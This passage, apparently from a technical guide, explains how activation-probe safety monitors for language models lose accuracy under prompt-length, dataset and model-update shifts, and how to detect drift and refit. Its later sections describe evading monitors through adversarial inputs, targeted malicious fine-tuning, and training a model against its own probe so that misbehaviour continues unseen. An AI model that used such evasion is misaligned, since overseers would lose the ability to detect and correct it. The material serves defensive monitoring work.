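When both classes move together, harmful cases still score higher than harmless ones as often as before. Only the calibration is lost, and moving the threshold by the same amount restores both error rates. When the harmful mean falls to 1, harmful cases outscore harmless ones less often, and no threshold can restore the monitor's performance. The FPR stays at 1%, so an operator who watches only false alarms would not notice the change. The wider spread worsens both calibration and ranking. Raising the threshold to 3.49 brings the FPR back to 1% but lowers the TPR to 70%.

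A new kind of harm may fit neither class. If it produces activations near −5, the monitor scores them as extremely safe, although they are five standard deviations from the safe mean. A separate check for activations far from both means would catch them. If the new harm produces activations near 0, this coordinate can't distinguish it from an ordinary request.

With many coordinates, the score of a shared-covariance monitor is wᵀx + b. If the mean activation moves by Δ, every score changes by wᵀΔ. If the covariance becomes Σ′, the variance of the scores becomes wᵀΣ′w. Shifts that leave the weighted sum unchanged have no effect, but the weights are largest where activations used to vary least, so a small shift there can make the monitor much less accurate. In the earlier two-dimensional example, if the second coordinate rises by 0.5 for every input and the thresholds stay fixed, the covariance-adjusted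 monitor's FPR rises from 1% to 7.6%, while that of the simple difference in means rises from 1% to only 1.4%. Adjusting for covariance improves accuracy on familiar data but makes the monitor more sensitive to this kind of shift.

### From short prompts to very long ones

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues described how a large change in prompt length affected the cyberattack probes Google DeepMind was building for Gemini. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that surround a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. An attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones.

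Dilution probably explains most of this. Suppose an attack contains 20 tokens that reveal it, and the attention probe gives each of them 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. Those 20 tokens receive 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 0.3% in a 900,000-token prompt.

Training on long prompts can help, but it took 22 times the resources. The team therefore looked for designs that learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. One design, MultiMax, replaces the weighted average with the highest token score. Another computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. The team also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best.

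| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Attention, switched to a maximum after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
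| AlphaEvolve's design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The windowed probe, which the team selected for further work, nearly matched the probe trained on long prompts. Switching the attention probe to a plain maximum after training was less successful. It caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts, because each extra token is another chance for a high score.

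The researchers set every probe's threshold using short validation prompts, so the probes may have missed some of the long attacks because those thresholds were poorly calibrated for long prompts. Dilution would also make the ranking of prompts by score less accurate, since ordinary variation between prompts can easily hide an attack that contributes 0.3% of the score.

The ordinary attention probe misses 88% of long attacks, but it did about as well as the new designs on public datasets where the training and test examples came from the same source. A builder who compared the probes only on such datasets would not have seen this weakness.

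The windowed probe missed about a quarter of conversations in which the user becomes malicious over several turns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help. The team reports that neither its designs nor its training data fully solved the problem of detecting these conversations or jailbreaks. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

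A Gaussian monitor that averages activations over the whole prompt would have the same dilution problem. TrajGuard's short moving window should avoid it. A monitor that uses only the last token's activations also avoids averaging, but it relies on the model's attention to carry evidence of the attack to the end of a very long prompt. A builder would need to test whether it does.

### Holding out whole datasets

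Researchers usually test a monitor by splitting each collection of examples into training and test portions. Fomin showed in February 2026 how much this overstates the performance of a monitor for malicious prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, but 0.912 on collections left out of its training. The chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

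The ordinary test is easier because a probe can learn to recognise the source of a prompt. Of the 17 collections, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so recognising one of these sources is enough to label the prompt correctly. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source from the raw activations 89% of the time. The problem also affected a collection that was half malicious, where the probe's accuracy was 94.5% when it had trained on other examples from the same source and 69.1% when it had not.

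Ranking and calibration both got worse. On the six collections with both kinds of prompt, AUROCs ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. The best threshold on the probability of harm ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so no single threshold would have suited all six.

Holding out a whole kind of harm was an even harder test. When Fomin left out both collections of direct harmful requests, the probe's accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. Leaving out both collections of jailbreaks lowered accuracy only from 71% to 70%, apparently because the probe could learn much of what it needed to detect jailbreaks from the remaining examples. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the collections or removing the directions that identify them, changed overall accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

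The study also contains one of the few direct tests of a Gaussian monitor under shift. Two collections of instructions hidden in emails and other documents account for more than the whole of the monitor's 5.8-point deficit against logistic regression. On the other fifteen combined, the Gaussian monitor was 2.9 points ahead. The two methods also had different false-positive rates at the default threshold, 3.1% for the Gaussian monitor and 6.8% for logistic regression. Fomin gives logistic regression's results at an FPR of 3.0% too, which allows a fairer comparison:

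| Kind of attack | Logistic regression, 6.8% FPR | Logistic regression, 3.0% FPR | Gaussian, 3.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 70% | 64% | 70% |
| Jailbreaks | 71% | 56% | 65% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 67% | 60% | 33% |
| Instructions in tool output | 99% | 88% | 100% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 79% | 54% | 84% |

The Gaussian figures are averages of the results for each collection, weighted by size, and two of the collections include a few harmless prompts. Even so, at a similar FPR the Gaussian monitor did better on four of the five kinds of attack. It did much worse on instructions hidden in documents, possibly because such a document resembles an ordinary one in most respects, so its activation lies close to the safe mean. Class statistics held up well under this shift for requests typed by users, but an operator whose model reads other people's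 documents should not rely on them alone.

The results for both methods agree with the moderator's loss of about 20 points when it moved between datasets. A builder should therefore hold out at least one entire source, preferably the one most like the expected traffic, and treat the result on that source as the better estimate.

### Probes that respond to keywords

A monitor can also fail when new inputs use familiar words for a different purpose. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (April 2026) traces some false alarms to how streaming probes learn. Each training label covers a whole exchange, and the usual methods let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result, so a probe can lower its training error by giving high scores to the names of dangerous agents. Adding harmless scientific conversations to the training data had not eliminated these false alarms.

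The proposed remedy averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens and penalises uneven scores only in harmless exchanges. The researchers measured performance on biology using AUROC restricted to FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. On Llama-3.1-8B, using eight windows raised the score from 65% to 79%, and adding the penalty raised it to 82%. Also penalising uneven scores in harmful exchanges generally worsened the results, probably because real evidence of harm can be scattered through a conversation.

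They then wrote 448 harmless prompts around 64 dangerous-sounding biological terms, using contexts such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. Every probe and a fine-tuned text classifier did worse on these than on the main tests, so classifying text instead of activations does not eliminate keyword reliance. The new probe's AUROC was higher than the previous streaming probe's by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 points on Qwen3-8B. Most of the probes still raised false alarms when users asked for strategy advice in a video game about spreading a disease.

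No design did best under every shift. The windowed attention probe that worked well on Gemini's long prompts scored 20% on a set of realistic biology conversations with Llama, compared with 68% for the new probe. Some shifts did little harm. When trained only on English, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on other languages, the same as a version trained on a mixture of languages.

A Gaussian monitor's means can pick up dangerous terms from the training examples, even though the monitor has no loss function that favours keywords. Schwarz's monitors picked up dangerous topics in a similar way.

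### When the model changes

Fine-tuning a model changes how it computes its activations, even for a prompt it has already processed. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to two open models, updated the models in twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes on them. The probes covered harmfulness, high stakes, private information and refusal.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for private information were the most fragile and probes for refusal the least. New probes fitted to the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models usually still encoded the distinction, but in a different direction.

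A monitor needs rechecking after a model update even if its AUROC is stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept both the probe and its threshold fixed through 16 public model updates. They made 18 comparisons, each with a threshold set for a 1% FPR. The FPR at least doubled in ten of them and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would add about 1.4 million false alarms a day for a system handling 10 million exchanges daily. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058.

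If harmless scores are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the FPR at threshold T is

P(Z > (T − m)/s)

where Z is a standard normal variable. With an unchanged spread, a rise from 1.01% to 15.12% needs a shift of only about 1.3 standard deviations. Shire and Kim tested this kind of two-number model on 63 combinations of update and layer. It accounted for the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of them, and in 77% of the 22 where the FPR had moved appreciably. They needed the change in spread as well as the change in mean, so subtracting the new mean from every score would not have been enough.

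Models still in training can change even faster. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes matched to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. But some probes still work after fine-tuning. In the April study of streaming probes, researchers fine-tuned Llama to read five simple ciphers. Probes from the original model then detected harmful requests in those ciphers with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99, up from about 0.6 before the model could read them. The study did not report whether the old thresholds still gave the intended FPR.

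### Checking for drift and refitting

A change in the model and a change in the inputs require different checks. To test a model update, the operator can run stored harmless prompts through the new version and compare their scores with those from the old version. This check cannot reveal new user behaviour, because the prompts stay the same. The alarm rate on live traffic responds to both kinds of change, but it doesn't show which one occurred or whether any extra alarms are correct.

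Shire and Kim estimated the new FPR from the mean and spread of stored harmless prompts' scores. In their first set of comparisons, covering many layers, this method flagged 92% of the cases in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases with these large FPR changes. A general test for any difference between the old and new scores flagged more of them but cleared only 54% of the other cases. An operator should therefore estimate the FPR at the threshold in use.

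Re-setting the threshold on those same harmless prompts brought the average FPR to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target and required no new labels. The prompts have to be trustworthy, because with 1,000 of them and a 1% target, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. When harmful prompts with very high scores made up 1% of the set, the new threshold was so high that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. An operator should restrict who can edit the stored set and should not fill it automatically from live traffic.

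The operator needs labelled harmful examples to test whether the monitor still detects harm, because none of these checks shows that. Old examples can show whether an update has damaged detection of familiar harms, and fresh ones can also reveal new kinds of harm that the monitor misses. If the TPR has fallen at the intended FPR, refitting the monitor on the new model's activations shows whether they still separate harmful from harmless examples. If the refitted monitor does well, the old statistics were probably outdated. If it also does badly, the builder may need another layer, better examples or another kind of monitor.

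Refitting a Gaussian monitor after a model update requires the original labelled texts. Running totals of activations make it easy to add new examples while the model stays the same, but they are useless once it changes. The operator has to run every example through the new version, recompute the means and covariance, and choose a new threshold. This is a small job for 10,000 short prompts, so it makes sense to refit after every fine-tuning run instead of waiting for evidence that the monitor has degraded.

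If labelled examples are unavailable, the operator can run unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones. Duan reports that this repaired all 111 damaged probes in a targeted test, but the standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half its lost AUROC or reached 0.70. Shire and Kim found that one such map left the FPR more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in every case they tested, and another did so in about half, so the operator should still reset the threshold after using a map.

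### Inputs and models that evade the monitor

Researchers have shown that inputs and models can be made to defeat activation monitors. *AI Deception* lists evasion of interpretability and auditing tools among the field's main challenges.

High average accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a monitor will stop a deliberate attacker. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of attacks in a test. If each of an attacker's attempts had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 92%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. Under the same assumption of independence, the attacker would set off an average of 19 alarms before the first success. Reviewing accounts with repeated alarms can therefore stop some attacks that a monitor judging each request separately would eventually let through.

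The evidence on how activation monitors compare with text classifiers under attack is mixed. *Activation Monitoring*, a comparison from 2024, found simple probes competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy and more robust to adversarial pressure, whatever level of access the attacker had. Both the classifiers and the attacks have changed since then. In the 2026 tests by Kramár and colleagues, the result depended on the attack:

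| Monitor | Known jailbreaks missed | Newly disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Windowed attention probe | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The windowed probe was the best of these monitors on published jailbreaks but much worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the newly disguised attacks. An operator who tested only known jailbreaks would have badly overestimated it. Even the results on the disguised attacks may be optimistic, because one model wrote each attack in a single attempt, without learning from the monitor's response. Fomin similarly cautions that holding out datasets measures ordinary distribution shift, not resistance to someone trying to evade the monitor. The April study also did not test its probes against attackers who adapt to them.

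An attacker can also evade the monitor by updating the model. Shire and Kim tested malicious updates, each aimed at a single category of harm. For one of the three categories, the update reduced detection in three of five runs without being flagged by either the AUROC rule or the estimate from harmless prompts. A check that the researchers added afterwards, using labelled harmful prompts from every category, flagged the update in all three runs. This is a strong reason to keep labelled prompts for each kind of harm that matters, because an average over all categories can hide a loss of detection in one.

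Developers can cause a similar problem by accident if they train a model to get low scores from its own monitor. The score can fall because the model stops misbehaving, or because its activations change while the misbehaviour continues. A low score doesn't distinguish these outcomes, because the training optimised the score itself. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe can become unreliable for this reason. It therefore also tests probes that the researchers update, or refit from scratch, on the same labelled examples after each change to the model. A refitted probe can track the original distinction as the model's representation of it changes, but it may still miss a version of the behaviour that those examples don't contain.

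A developer who trains a model against a monitor should judge the result by the model's behaviour on cases with known labels. A second monitor, fitted on other examples and kept out of the training, also helps. If the first monitor's score improves but the second monitor's score and the behavioural test results do not, the training has probably made the first monitor less reliable instead of fixing the model.

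### How much several monitors help

A second monitor helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. In the one-coordinate example, one monitor at a 1% FPR misses 4.7% of harmful cases. If either of two monitors can stop a reply, each has to run at an FPR of about 0.5% to keep the total near 1%, and each then misses 7.7%. Together they miss only 0.6% if their errors are independent, but 7.7% if they miss the same cases, which is worse than using one monitor at 1%.

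Probes fitted to different layers or examples differ somewhat, but a change in the model can shift all their scores at once. A separate text classifier is less affected, because its scores on a given text don't change when the monitored model does. *Activation Monitoring* found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, and in Anthropic's tests on weapons questions, combining the two caught more attacks.

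But these measurements cover a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who knows about both monitors can search for cases that both miss. The monitors' errors may then no longer be independent, even if they were in testing. Operators should have testers attack the combined system, and do so again whenever the model, the monitors or the thresholds change.

Some safeguards limit the damage even when every monitor has been fooled, because they do not depend on recognising harm. An operator can require a person's approval before an agent moves money or changes access rights, and can give the agent access only to what its task requires. For actions that the operator cannot undo, these limits are a better safeguard than a further improvement in the monitor's average accuracy.
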